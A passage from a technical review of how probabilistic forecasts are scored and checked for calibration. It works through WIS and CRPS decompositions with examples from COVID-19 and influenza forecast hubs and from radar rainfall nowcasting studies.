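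$$\mathrm{Overprediction}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12[m-y]_++\sum_{k=1}^{K}[l_k-y]_+\right)$$

$$\mathrm{Underprediction}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12[y-m]_++\sum_{k=1}^{K}[y-u_k]_+\right)$$

The UK Health Security Agency reports a median with a 50% and a 90% interval. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format for scoring. Suppose a forecast of hospital admissions has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 85 to 120 and a 90% interval from 60 to 170, and 130 people are admitted. The interval widths contribute 0.25 × 35 + 0.05 × 110 = 14.25. The outcome is 30 above the median and 10 above the 50% interval, which adds 0.5 × 30 + 10 = 25. Dividing by 2.5 gives a dispersion part of 5.7, an underprediction part of 10 and a WIS of 15.7 admissions.

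The WIS approaches the CRPS as the number of evenly spaced intervals grows. Bracher and colleagues scored 26 models from the 2016–17 FluSight season with both, and the WIS computed from 23 quantiles gave almost exactly the same results as the CRPS.

### The same split with a single point as the reference

These three parts are the components of the Cramér distance for a reference that consists of one value. All central intervals of such a reference have both ends at y. If we put y in place of b₁ and b₂ in the general formulas, they reduce to

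$$\mathrm{Shift}_+=\int_0^1[l_\alpha-y]_+\,d\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{Shift}_-=\int_0^1[y-u_\alpha]_+\,d\alpha$$

$$\mathrm{Disp}_+=\tfrac12\int_0^1(1-\alpha)(u_\alpha-l_\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The plus shift component measures overprediction, as the average distance by which the outcome falls below the forecast's intervals, and the minus shift component measures underprediction. The dispersion component has the factor 1 − α because the general formula compares an interval of F only with intervals of G that have at least as much coverage. The WIS replaces the integrals with averages over the intervals the teams submitted.

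Resin and colleagues point out this equivalence and give a shorter expression for dispersion. An outcome equal to the forecast median lies inside every central interval, so it adds no penalty and the whole score is dispersion. The dispersion component is thus CRPS(F, m), the score the forecast would receive if the outcome equaled its median m. In the hospital example, an outcome of 100 would have scored 5.7.

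### Dispersion measures width, not excess width

A single observation has no width, so every forecast that isn't a single value is wider than its reference. The plus dispersion component is therefore positive even for a perfect forecast. The minus dispersion component is always zero, so the only sign that a forecast is too narrow is larger penalties.

To interpret the dispersion part, a forecaster needs to know how large it would be for a calibrated forecast. Suppose the outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1, and the forecast is normal with the right mean and standard deviation σ. Two draws from the forecast differ by 2σ/√π on average, and a draw differs from the median by σ√(2/π). The dispersion component is the second amount minus half the first:

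$$\mathrm{Disp}=\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt\pi}\approx0.234\,\sigma$$

The difference between a draw from the forecast and the outcome has variance 1 + σ², so the expected CRPS is

$$\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{CRPS}=\sqrt{\frac{2(1+\sigma^2)}{\pi}}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}$$

For a calibrated forecast, this is 1/√π, or 0.564, and dispersion makes up a fraction √2 − 1 of it, or about 41%. The table also includes two forecasts with the right width but the wrong mean.

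| Forecast | Dispersion | Overprediction | Underprediction | Expected CRPS | Dispersion share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.234 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.564 | 41% |
| Standard deviation 2 | 0.467 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.656 | 71% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.610 | 19% |
| Mean too high by 0.57 | 0.234 | 0.359 | 0.063 | 0.656 | 36% |
| Mean too low by 0.57 | 0.234 | 0.063 | 0.359 | 0.656 | 36% |

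The benchmark hardly depends on the number of intervals. For a calibrated normal forecast, the dispersion share of the WIS is 42% with the hubs' 23 quantiles and 40% with only a median, a 50% interval and a 90% interval.

The dispersion share tests a forecast's width only if the forecast is unbiased. Bias increases the penalties and so lowers the share, which can make a biased forecast of the right width look too narrow. Bias can also hide excess width. A forecast that is twice as wide as it should be and 1.7 standard deviations too high has a dispersion share of 41%, the same as a perfect forecast.

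*Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* split the CRPS by epidemic phase for outbreaks in London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona. Two models that assumed no slowdown in transmission, or only a slow one, greatly overpredicted cases before the peak. Two others had small scores consisting mostly of dispersion, which the paper takes as a sign of good calibration. The low scores show that those forecasts were accurate. A large dispersion share means that the penalties for overprediction and underprediction are relatively small, but it doesn't establish good calibration, because an unbiased forecast that is too wide also has a large dispersion share.

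Bracher and colleagues give an example in which the parts need a calibration check beside them. They compared one-week-ahead forecasts from two models, KCDE and SARIMA, during the 2016–17 influenza season. The models' dispersion parts were similar, but SARIMA had larger penalties, and its average WIS was 0.35 percentage points against 0.25 for KCDE. The 80% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes for SARIMA and 100% for KCDE. Hardly any outcomes fell in the outer tenths of KCDE's PIT histogram. The model with the better score was therefore also the more over-dispersed one, at least in that season, and a comparison of the dispersion parts alone would not have revealed it. (The paper's description of L-shaped and J-shaped PIT histograms reverses the direction of the bias.)

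The total score isn't very sensitive to width either. In the table, doubling the standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 16%, and halving it raises it by only 8%. Two FluSight models in the comparison of 26 had accurate central forecasts but distributions that were too narrow, with thin tails. Their WIS was comparatively good, but their logarithmic score, which depends on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, was exceptionally poor. A large gap between a model's ranks on these two scores can therefore be a sign of under-dispersion.

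### Unequal penalties without bias

The expected overprediction and underprediction parts are equal for a symmetric forecast with no bias, but not for a skewed one. Skewed forecasts are common in epidemiology because case counts can't fall below zero but can rise several-fold.

Suppose that every forecast is an exponential distribution with mean 1 and that the outcomes really follow it. The upper end of the interval with coverage α has a probability of (1 − α)/2 above it. An exponential variable that exceeds a threshold exceeds it by 1 on average, however high the threshold is. The expected underprediction part is therefore

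$$\int_0^1\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,d\alpha=0.25$$

Outcomes below the lower end are just as frequent, but they miss by less because they can't be negative. If τ is the probability below the lower end, that end lies at −ln(1 − τ), and the expected miss is −ln(1 − τ) − τ. Averaged over all coverages, this gives

$$2\int_0^{1/2}\big(-\ln(1-\tau)-\tau\big)\,d\tau=0.75-\ln 2\approx0.057$$

The underprediction part is more than four times as large as the overprediction part, although the forecast is perfect and its PIT histogram is flat. Dispersion contributes 0.193 of the total 0.5, or 39%, which is close to the benchmark for normal forecasts.

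Scoring the logarithms of the counts reduces the influence of the upper tail, but it doesn't guarantee equal penalties. The logarithm of an exponential variable, for example, has a long lower tail, which reverses the imbalance.

A better check for bias is the share of outcomes that exceed the forecast median, which should be half, whatever the shape of the distribution. Forecasters can also calculate a benchmark by drawing artificial outcomes from each forecast, scoring them and averaging each of the three parts of the score. If the penalties for underprediction are much larger for the real outcomes than for the artificial ones, the forecasts are too low or too narrow. Drawing outcomes from a forecast with only 23 quantiles requires an assumption about the shape of the tails.

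### COVID-19 deaths in the United States, 2020–2021

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covers forecasts of weekly reported deaths from the first year and a half of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The evaluation period was 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, and included the first winter surge and the Delta wave. Twenty-eight models met the inclusion criteria and forecast deaths in up to 55 locations: the 50 states, four other jurisdictions and the whole country.

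The main measure was the relative WIS, which compares a model's average score with that of a simple baseline and adjusts for the difficulty of the forecasts each team made. The baseline's median was the latest week's death count, and its spread came from past weekly changes. The table gives results for seven of the 28 models, averaged over the 50 states and horizons of one to four weeks.

| Model | Outcomes in 50% interval | Outcomes in 95% interval | Relative WIS |
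|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 41% | 84% | 0.75 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 70% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |

The ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, had the best score. Most models' intervals contained too few outcomes. Only the ensemble, UMass-MechBayes and UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM came within five percentage points of the target for the 95% interval.

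Two models with the same relative WIS had very different coverage. About half of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals of USC-SI_kJalpha, compared with 16% for GT-DeepCOVID. If the first model's forecasts were normal and unbiased, they were only about 0.4 times as wide as they should have been. Correcting the width would then have lowered its expected CRPS by only 11%, so a team that looked only at its rank would have had little reason to widen its intervals.

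UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM's 50% intervals contained more than 50% of outcomes, and its 95% intervals contained fewer than 95%. Its forecasts were probably too wide in the middle and too narrow in the tails, which a single measure of spread cannot describe.

Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally incurred larger penalties for underprediction than for overprediction. This alone doesn't prove that the models were biased downwards, because calibrated forecasts of a skewed quantity would show the same pattern. The results at longer horizons are stronger evidence of bias. Four-week-ahead forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week-ahead forecasts. For the teams that forecast further ahead, all three parts of the score grew with the horizon, and the underprediction penalty grew most, while the coverage of the 95% intervals stayed the same or fell. Calibrated forecasts that widened with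 the horizon would also have larger penalties, but their coverage would not fall. Cramer and colleagues conclude that the models underestimated how much deaths could rise.

### What happens at turning points

The models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan, at least 95% did, but only because the intervals were very wide. The ensemble there still forecast too few deaths during the rise and too many during the decline.

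Over a complete wave, these errors can cancel in a signed average, as HadGEM2-ES's hot and cool cells did on the map of Europe. The two penalties don't cancel, but summing them over the wave makes a forecast biased in alternating directions look like one that is too narrow. Reporting the parts separately for periods of growth and decline is therefore useful.

Forecasts for other countries and diseases had similar problems. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* examined forecasts from 2020 to 2022 around the largest peaks in four jurisdictions. Forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high, while forecasts made within a week of the peak, before or after, tended to be too high.

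However, evaluators identify peaks and surges from the outcomes, and this selection makes even perfect forecasts look biased. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster knows each day's true mean. On days when the observation turns out to be 2, the mean of the ideal forecast is 1 on average, because high observations are partly due to chance. An evaluator who looked only at those days would conclude that the forecasts were one unit too low on average. Cramer and colleagues add that judging models only at turning points may reward models that regularly predict dramatic changes, even when none occur.

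Evaluators can avoid this effect if they group the forecasts by something known when the teams made them, such as whether deaths had risen over the previous two weeks. A calibrated forecaster who has used this information should show no bias in either group.

### Influenza admissions, 2022–2025

The CDC now coordinates similar forecasts of weekly influenza hospital admissions. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) examined three seasons, with 26 to 30 teams in each. Forecasts covered the current week and the next three. The CDC's operational ensemble takes the unweighted median of the teams' submitted values at each quantile level. The study compared it with ensembles that gave more weight to teams with a better WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks.

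| Season | National: in 50% interval | National: in 95% interval | States: in 50% interval | States: in 95% interval | States: average WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 81.2% | 62 |
| 2023–24 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 50.7% | 92.1% | 43 |
| 2024–25 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 61.3% | 91.4% | 75 |

These figures are for the operational ensemble, and the results for states include territories. The 95% intervals contained too few outcomes in every season. In 2024–25, the 50% intervals contained too many, the same combination as in UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM's COVID-19 forecasts. The season had several peaks and rapid changes, so the intervals may have been too wide in quiet weeks and missed the outcomes when admissions changed quickly.

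The differences between seasons are less certain than they look when reported to several decimals. The national results for 2024–25 come from 84 comparisons (21 weeks with four horizons each), and neighbouring weeks share most of their errors. State results add more comparisons, but influenza tends to rise and fall in many states at once. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports different coverage for the FluSight ensemble that season, with 50% of outcomes in the 50% interval and 76% in the 90% interval. The outer intervals were too narrow in both evaluations, but the middle of the forecast was too wide only in the one by Frutos and colleagues.

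Frutos and colleagues report the total WIS without its three parts, but their comparison of ensembles indicates the direction of the errors while national admissions were rising. During the rises in late 2023 and early 2025, the best-performing weighted ensembles predicted more admissions than the operational ensemble and came closer to the observed numbers, so the operational forecasts were too low. For states and territories, the weighted ensembles also brought the coverage of the 95% interval closer to its target in all three seasons. However, no weighting method was consistently best, and Frutos and colleagues suggest that the unweighted median may remain the better choice for now because it is stable.

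The way an ensemble combines its members also affects its width. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compared several methods on influenza admissions. Taking the median of the models' quantiles, as the CDC does, gave 95% intervals that contained 81% of outcomes. Averaging the models' probabilities instead raised this to 96% and improved the average WIS from 37.7 to 34.4. When probabilities are averaged, disagreement between models widens the forecast. This made the pooled climate ensemble too wide, but it helped here because the median's 95% intervals were too narrow. The 50% intervals became slightly too wide, however, containing 57% of outcomes.

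Too much coverage is also a fault, although evaluators don't always treat it as one. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the 95% intervals for influenza admissions up to 28 days ahead contained 99.6% of the data. The paper calls this coverage good, but the excess over 95% suggests that the intervals were wider than necessary.

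### Separating miscalibration from the difficulty of the forecast

Another way to split a score compares each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that follow forecasts like it, not with a single outcome. This restores a reference that has a width. The expected score becomes

$$\mathrm{E}\,S=\mathrm{UNC}-\mathrm{DSC}+\mathrm{MCB}$$

Uncertainty (UNC) is the score of a constant forecast based on the overall distribution of outcomes, so it depends only on how variable the outcomes are. Discrimination (DSC) is how much the issued forecasts improve on that score after all their systematic errors are corrected. Miscalibration (MCB) is how much those corrections improve the score of the issued forecasts. It is zero for an auto-calibrated forecast, however wide that forecast is.

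In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the outcomes have an overall variance of 2, which gives an uncertainty of 0.80 for the CRPS. The ideal forecaster has a discrimination of 0.23 and no miscalibration, so the expected score is 0.56. If the forecaster doubles every standard deviation, the miscalibration rises to 0.09, but the discrimination stays the same because the forecasts contain the same information. Unlike a dispersion share of 41% or 71%, which means little without a benchmark, a miscalibration of zero has the same meaning for every shape of distribution.

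Meteorologists developed this kind of split for squared errors in the 1960s and 1970s, and statisticians later extended it to quantile forecasts and the CRPS. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) extended it to the interval score, because correct overall coverage can hide errors that offset each other. Some popular methods achieve the right overall coverage with intervals of a fixed length, regardless of how hard each case is to predict.

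Forecasters rarely issue exactly the same interval often enough to show which outcomes follow it. Allen and colleagues therefore use isotonic distributional regression, which pools information from similar forecasts by assuming that outcomes tend to be higher when both ends of the forecast interval are higher. For each issued interval, the method estimates a distribution of outcomes, and the quantiles of that distribution form a corrected interval. The evaluator then scores the issued intervals, the corrected intervals and one constant interval used for all cases. Miscalibration is the issued intervals' score minus the corrected intervals' score, and discrimination is the constant interval's score minus the corrected intervals' score.

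Strictly, this tests isotonic calibration, which is weaker than auto-calibration but much stronger than correct overall coverage. Isotonic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent if the true quantiles of the outcome rise with the ends of the interval, which Allen and colleagues consider a natural requirement for informative forecasts. With few outcomes, the regression fits some of the noise, so even a perfect forecaster can appear slightly miscalibrated.

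The miscalibration term has no sign, so it does not show the direction of an error. In the table of normal forecasts, the forecast that is twice as wide as it should be, the one that is 0.57 too high and the one that is 0.57 too low all have an expected CRPS of 0.656 and a miscalibration of 0.092. The overprediction and underprediction terms distinguish the last two directly. With the newer method, the evaluator can find the direction by comparing the issued intervals with the corrected ones. Lower corrected intervals indicate an upward bias, and shorter ones indicate over-dispersion.

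The term can also miss the errors at turning points. Suppose a model issues an interval of 80 to 120 admissions both when an epidemic is growing and when it is shrinking. Outcomes are mostly above 100 in the first case and mostly below 100 in the second, but the pooled outcomes are spread across the interval as forecast. Because the regression uses only the interval as input, it treats both cases alike and makes no correction. The model's failure to use the trend lowers its discrimination instead. Detecting the two opposite biases requires evaluating weeks that followed a rise separately from weeks that followed a fall.

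## Radar rainfall forecasts: measuring how far a rank histogram is from flat

In nowcasting, forecasters use radar images to predict where it will rain over the next hour or two. Germany's national radar composite has about a million pixels and a new image every five minutes, so a nowcasting model soon produces billions of forecasts to check. Developers often reduce each resulting rank histogram to a single number, which measures the histogram's distance from a flat one rather than the distance in millimetres between forecast and observation.

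### Summarising a histogram in one number

Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *IRENE*, use the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from flat. If $p_r$ is the share of observations with rank r in an ensemble of K members,

$$\mathrm{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{r=1}^{K+1}\Big(p_r-\frac{1}{K+1}\Big)^2}$$

The chi-squared statistic for n observations equals n(K + 1)² times the squared RMSD. For the ten days with a four-member ensemble, the RMSD is 0.14. If the proportions stay the same, chi-squared grows with the number of days but the RMSD doesn't, so the RMSD is better for comparing archives of different lengths. But chance alone makes the RMSD positive even for a perfect forecast. With ten members, it is about 0.03 after 100 independent observations and 0.009 after 1,000.

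Neither measure accounts for the order of the ranks, so rearranging the bars of a U-shaped histogram into a dome would reverse the diagnosis without changing either number. The mean and variance of the PIT values do depend on the order. A mean below 1/2 indicates an upward bias, and a variance below 1/12 suggests over-dispersion. For ranks, *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2017) uses Z = (rank − 1)/K and multiplies its variance by 12K/(K + 2), so that a flat histogram gives 1.

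The table gives these summaries for the normal forecasts whose histogram shapes appeared earlier. The observations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column is the area metric between the PIT values and the uniform distribution.

| Forecast | Mean PIT | 12 × PIT variance | RMSD, ten bins | Area to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.138 |
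| Standard deviation 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.070 | 0.102 |

The second forecast has the right width, but its variance is below 1 because the bias crowds the PIT values towards zero. The variance therefore measures spread reliably only when the mean is close to 1/2.

Taillardat and colleagues compared Météo-France's 35-member ensemble forecasts with four years of six-hour rainfall at 87 stations. The mean of Z was 0.416 and the normalised variance was 1.06, so the ensemble was too wet and slightly too narrow. For normal distributions, a bias of this size would by itself lower the variance to about 0.96, so the ensemble was probably narrower than 1.06 suggests.

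After statistical correction with quantile regression forests, the mean and variance were 0.501 and 1.000, and the CRPS fell from 0.47 to 0.42. Another method builds an ensemble from the outcomes of similar past forecasts. One version of it also had a nearly perfect mean and variance (0.505 and 1.005), but its CRPS was 0.54, worse than the uncorrected ensemble's 0.47.

A test can also take the order of the ranks into account. Taillardat and colleagues use one, developed by Jolliffe and Primo and extended by Zamo, that checks separately for a slope, a U or dome, and a wave. In the ten-day example, the slope accounts for the whole chi-squared statistic of 5. This is below the general test's threshold of 9.5 but above the threshold of 3.8 for a test of slope alone. Ten independent days would therefore count as evidence of bias if the forecaster had decided to test for it before seeing the histogram.

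These thresholds assume that each observation has its own fresh ensemble. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (2026) warns that standard tests can fail when the PIT values come from a finite reference sample. If 81 observed maxima are all ranked among the same 81 values from a climate model, sampling error in the model's values affects every rank. Even for a perfect model, the chi-squared statistic for a histogram with a few broad bins would then average about twice what the test assumes.

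Very large samples cause a different problem. Hardly any model is exactly right, so with enough data a significance test rejects nearly all of them (Ling and Mahadevan, 2012, *Quantitative model validation techniques*). With billions of pixels, the size of the histogram's deviation from flat is more informative than whether a test rejects the model.

### The area under the PIT values, and why its sign is reversed

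Let H(u) be the share of PIT values at or below u. For a calibrated forecast, H follows the diagonal from 0 to 1. The area under H is one minus the mean PIT value, and the area under the diagonal is 1/2, so

$$\int_0^1\big(H(u)-u\big)\,du=\tfrac12-\text{mean PIT}$$

The signed area between the curve and the diagonal is thus the same measure of bias as the mean PIT, and it is positive for an upward bias. For a forecast whose only error is being too wide or too narrow, like the last two in the table, the parts above and below the diagonal cancel, so the signed area is zero. The area metric counts both parts as positive, so it detects the error but doesn't show its direction.

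The decomposition into shift and dispersion can show whether a forecast is too high or too low, and too wide or too narrow, but both signs are reversed on the PIT scale. A forecast that is too high gives PIT values that are too low, and one that is too wide gives PIT values that are too concentrated, because the observations keep falling near its centre. The forecast with standard deviation 2 is too wide and therefore has a minus dispersion component, of 0.102. The decomposition does not fully separate the two faults. The forecast that is 0.5 too high has the correct width, but it has a minus dispersion component of 0.019 as well as a minus shift component of 0.119.

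Engineers use the area to uniform to check computer simulations against experiments. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008) describe this practice, which others call u-pooling, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*. The engineer computes a PIT value for each measurement from the prediction for that experiment, pools the values, and measures the area between their distribution and the diagonal. The experiments can measure different quantities, such as rainfall and temperature, because every PIT value lies between 0 and 1.

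An example from the same paper shows how the two scales differ. Predicted rainfall is roughly normal with mean 810 mm and variance 1,700, and the observations are 770, 790, 820 and 865 mm. The area metric is about 12 mm. (The paper gives almost 40 mm, which doesn't fit its stated variance.) The four PIT values are 0.17, 0.31, 0.60 and 0.91, and their area to uniform is 0.070. The smallest area possible with four values is 0.0625, so this is almost as flat as possible. But the same 0.070 could come from errors of a few millimetres or a few metres. Ferson and colleagues acknowledge that pooling loses the original units, and suggest converting the PIT values back to a common physical scale if a decision requires one.

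Pooling also helps find a bias that has the same direction in all the experiments, which Ling and Mahadevan call directional bias. Opposite biases in different experiments would make the model look under-dispersed instead, as they did for the mean-biased forecaster.

*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) extends u-pooling to predictions made up of a range of possible distributions. Each observation then has an interval of PIT values instead of a single value. The paper measures the area between the pooled lower and upper bounds, but that area mainly reflects how vague the prediction is. A precise prediction has no gap between its bounds, even if it is biased.

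### A German test with two sets of weather

All these summaries assume that the observations represent the conditions in which people will use the forecast. In nowcasting they often don't, because heavy rain is rare but important, and many datasets therefore contain far more rainy cases than occur in real weather. Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, tested how this affects a model's evaluation. "Wet-biased" here refers to the choice of cases, not to a fault in the radar.

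The models turn three satellite images, taken over half an hour, into radar images for the present and for 15 and 30 minutes ahead. They are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible rain image remains. Starting from 20 different noise patterns gives a 20-member ensemble. The data cover Germany from May to October, with 2015–2018 for training and 2020 for testing.

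Metzl and colleagues built a wet-biased and a uniform version of both the training set and the test set. For the wet-biased versions, they kept a completely dry sequence of radar images with a probability of 0.4% and always kept a sequence with rain of 1 mm per hour everywhere. The uniform versions were simple random samples of the same size, with 425,713 sequences for training and 122,644 for testing. The two models differed only in their training set.

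The observation at every pixel in the central part of each image was ranked within the ensemble. The mean-rank bias, b = 2 × mean(Z) − 1, summarises these ranks, where Z is the rank scaled to run from 0 to 1. The value of b ranges from −1, when all observations lie below the ensemble, to +1, when all lie above it. A negative value means the model forecasts too much rain.

Radars measure reflectivity in dBZ, a logarithmic scale on which 10 dBZ corresponds to about 0.1 mm of rain per hour. Metzl and colleagues left out pixels that were dry (below 10 dBZ) in the observation and all 20 members. At the remaining pixels, they treated values below 10 dBZ as tied and broke the ties at random. Leaving out the all-dry pixels does not bias the rank histogram of a calibrated ensemble, because the rule treats the observation exactly like a member. Leaving out every pixel with a dry observation would remove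 low ranks and make even a calibrated ensemble look too dry.

| | Wet-trained model, uniform test | Wet-trained model, wet-biased test | Uniformly trained model, uniform test | Uniformly trained model, wet-biased test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-rank bias | −0.065 | +0.260 | −0.045 | +0.295 |
| Frequency bias, 10 dBZ | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.59 |
| Frequency bias, 30 dBZ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
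| Frequency bias, 38 dBZ | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

The frequency bias is the number of pixels where forecast rain exceeds a threshold divided by the number where observed rain exceeds it. The higher thresholds correspond to roughly 2.6 and 10 mm per hour.

The mean-rank bias changes sign with the test set, however the model was trained. On the uniform test set, both models forecast too much rain. On the wet-biased set, the same forecasts appear far too dry, which would lead a developer to add rain. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this change. Metzl and colleagues resampled whole weeks of weather to avoid treating neighbouring pixels and hours as independent evidence. For the wet-trained model, the 95% intervals were −0.079 to −0.051 on the uniform set and +0.224 to +0.292 on the wet-biased set.

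The mean rank alone does not show that, in the real mix of weather, the models forecast light rain too often and moderate or heavy rain too rarely. Light rain covers a much larger area, so it determines the sign of the mean-rank bias. Raising the exclusion threshold to 20 dBZ eliminated the wet-trained model's negative bias on the uniform test set.

### How the choice of cases creates or hides a bias

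The effect resembles the bias from picking out epidemic peaks after the event. Suppose that rain follows 30 out of 100 similar satellite images and a forecaster correctly gives rain a 30% chance each time. If the test set keeps all 30 rainy cases but only 7 of the 70 dry ones, rain follows 81% of its images, and the correct forecast of 30% looks much too low.

In general, if a(y) is the probability of keeping a case with outcome y, and p(y | x) is the true distribution of outcomes given the information x, the distribution in the test set is

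$$p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)\propto a(y)\,p(y\mid x)$$

Training and testing a model on data selected in the same way can hide a bias. An ideal model trained on the 37 cases would learn to forecast an 81% chance of rain. Its rank histogram on a similar test set would be flat, but in use it would forecast rain far too often.

The real models showed only part of this second effect. Wet-biased training lowered the mean-rank bias on the uniform test set by just 0.020, and the wet-trained model was still far from calibrated on the wet-biased test set. Uniform training removed about 30% of the wet-trained model's excess light rain, and the rest seems to come from the model itself. Wet-biased training did help the model locate rain better at every threshold. Metzl and colleagues therefore defend it as a reasonable trade-off but want developers to evaluate and tune models on representative data.

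If the developers recorded a(y), they can correct a wet-biased test set by weighting each case by 1/a(y). In the example, each dry case then counts ten times, which brings rain back to 30%. For the wet-trained model, this weighting gave a frequency bias of 1.540 at 10 dBZ, compared with 1.541 on the uniform test set. The authors did not reweight their rank histograms, though they could in principle have applied the same weights to the counts. Weighting cannot correct a test set if some kinds of case had no chance of selection, as in SEVIR, a widely used American collection of storm events.

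The 2021 paper on Google DeepMind's influential nowcasting model, Deep Generative Model of Rainfall (DGMR), includes a reweighted diagram indicating that the model forecasts too much rain and an unweighted rank histogram indicating that it forecasts too little. Metzl and colleagues note that the paper doesn't comment on this contradiction. Selecting test cases by outcome would produce it, and every published rank histogram in the studies they surveyed came from a wet-biased test set.

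Tuning on a wet-biased test set can make a model much worse. Metzl and colleagues varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the satellite images steer the diffusion model. Raising it from 1 to 4 reduced the mean-rank bias on the wet-biased test set from +0.260 to +0.056, but worsened it on the uniform test set from −0.065 to −0.219. On the uniform set, the model then forecast rain above 38 dBZ more than six times as often as it occurred.

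Measurement errors can mislead in similar ways. If a radar reads too low, a correct forecast looks too wet, but a model trained on the same radar reproduces the error and looks calibrated. Random errors affect the apparent spread. If the true values have standard deviation 1 and the measurement error has standard deviation 0.5, the observations have standard deviation 1.12. A normal forecast with the correct standard deviation of 1 then gets a normalised PIT variance of 1.13, as if it were too narrow, while one that is 12% too wide has a flat histogram. To account for this, Ling and Mahadevan treat an observation as the true value plus an error, and add the variance of the error to that of the prediction. For an ensemble, the equivalent is to add random errors of the right size to the members before ranking.

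### Flatness over the first two hours in Italy

Camilletti and colleagues used the RMSD to track how calibration changes with lead time. Their model, IRENE, predicts Italian radar rainfall in five-minute steps up to two hours ahead. The neural network receives new random noise at every time step, so its ten ensemble members diverge as the forecast progresses. They trained it mainly on a version of the CRPS adjusted for small ensembles, and trained two other variants to produce sharper images.

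IRENE was compared with two other ten-member ensembles, STEPS and DGMR. STEPS shifts the latest radar image with the estimated wind and adds random disturbances. DGMR was trained on British radar data and received no further training for Italy.

With ten members, a flat histogram has 9.1% of the observations in each rank. The RMSD of the three IRENE variants stayed below 0.015 throughout. Too many observations fell above all the STEPS members, up to about 15% at two hours. If the other bars were equal, its RMSD would be about 0.02. DGMR had roughly 17 to 20% of the observations in each of the outer ranks, which gives an RMSD of around 0.045.

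The RMSD does not show a change in the direction of IRENE's errors. At short lead times, the lowest rank held about 12% of observations, which suggests that the forecasts had too much rain. At 90 and 120 minutes, the highest rank had a similar excess, which suggests too little. If the remaining bars were equal, the RMSD would be about 0.009 in both cases, while the mean-rank bias would go from −0.03 to +0.03. Plotting the mean-rank bias next to the RMSD would have shown the reversal.

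Part of that reversal may come from the test set, which is also wet-biased. Camilletti and colleagues selected their cases by the average rainfall over a period that included part of the forecast window. A patch with an average of 1 mm per hour was more than 600 times as likely to enter the dataset as a dry one. At five minutes ahead, the latest radar images nearly determine the outcome, so this selection should have little effect on the ranks. As the outcome becomes less certain, the selected cases contain more rain that no forecaster could have foreseen, so even a perfect ensemble would develop an excess in the highest rank. Camilletti and colleagues conclude that STEPS underpredicts intense rain at long lead times, but without reweighting it is impossible to tell how much of the excess comes from STEPS rather than from the selection.

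Selection can't explain DGMR's histogram as easily, because its lowest rank is also overfull. The paper attributes the U-shape to under-dispersion and points to a storm in which the four DGMR members it shows look very similar. Under-dispersion is probably the main cause, but DGMR also weakened intense rain after about 40 minutes, so opposite biases in heavy and light rain could have contributed.

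The RMSD values also depend on how much of the map is dry. Unlike Metzl and colleagues, Camilletti and colleagues kept the pixels where the observation and all members were dry, and gave them random ranks. These pixels form a flat histogram. If they make up 80% of the total, the overall RMSD is a fifth of its value for the other pixels. RMSD values from two studies can therefore be compared only if both studies treat dry pixels the same way and have a similar share of them.

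### Ranks or millimetres

A rank histogram gives every pixel the same weight. Suppose 99 pixels have forecasts 0.1 mm per hour too low, while a storm over one more pixel brings 30 mm per hour more than forecast. The storm accounts for 1% of the ranks but 75% of the total error in millimetres. The rank histogram is therefore useful for checking whether the model is generally too wet, but flood planners need the error in millimetres.

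The measurement scale affects which pixels contribute most to the CRPS. Reflectivity in dBZ is logarithmic, so an error by a given factor counts equally in light and heavy rain. But Metzl and colleagues found that, on this scale, differences between values far below the threshold for rain dominated the CRPS, so they raised all values below 10 dBZ to 10 before scoring. The resulting score is a threshold-weighted CRPS, which remains proper because it changes the scale of the forecast variable instead of selecting cases by their outcome.

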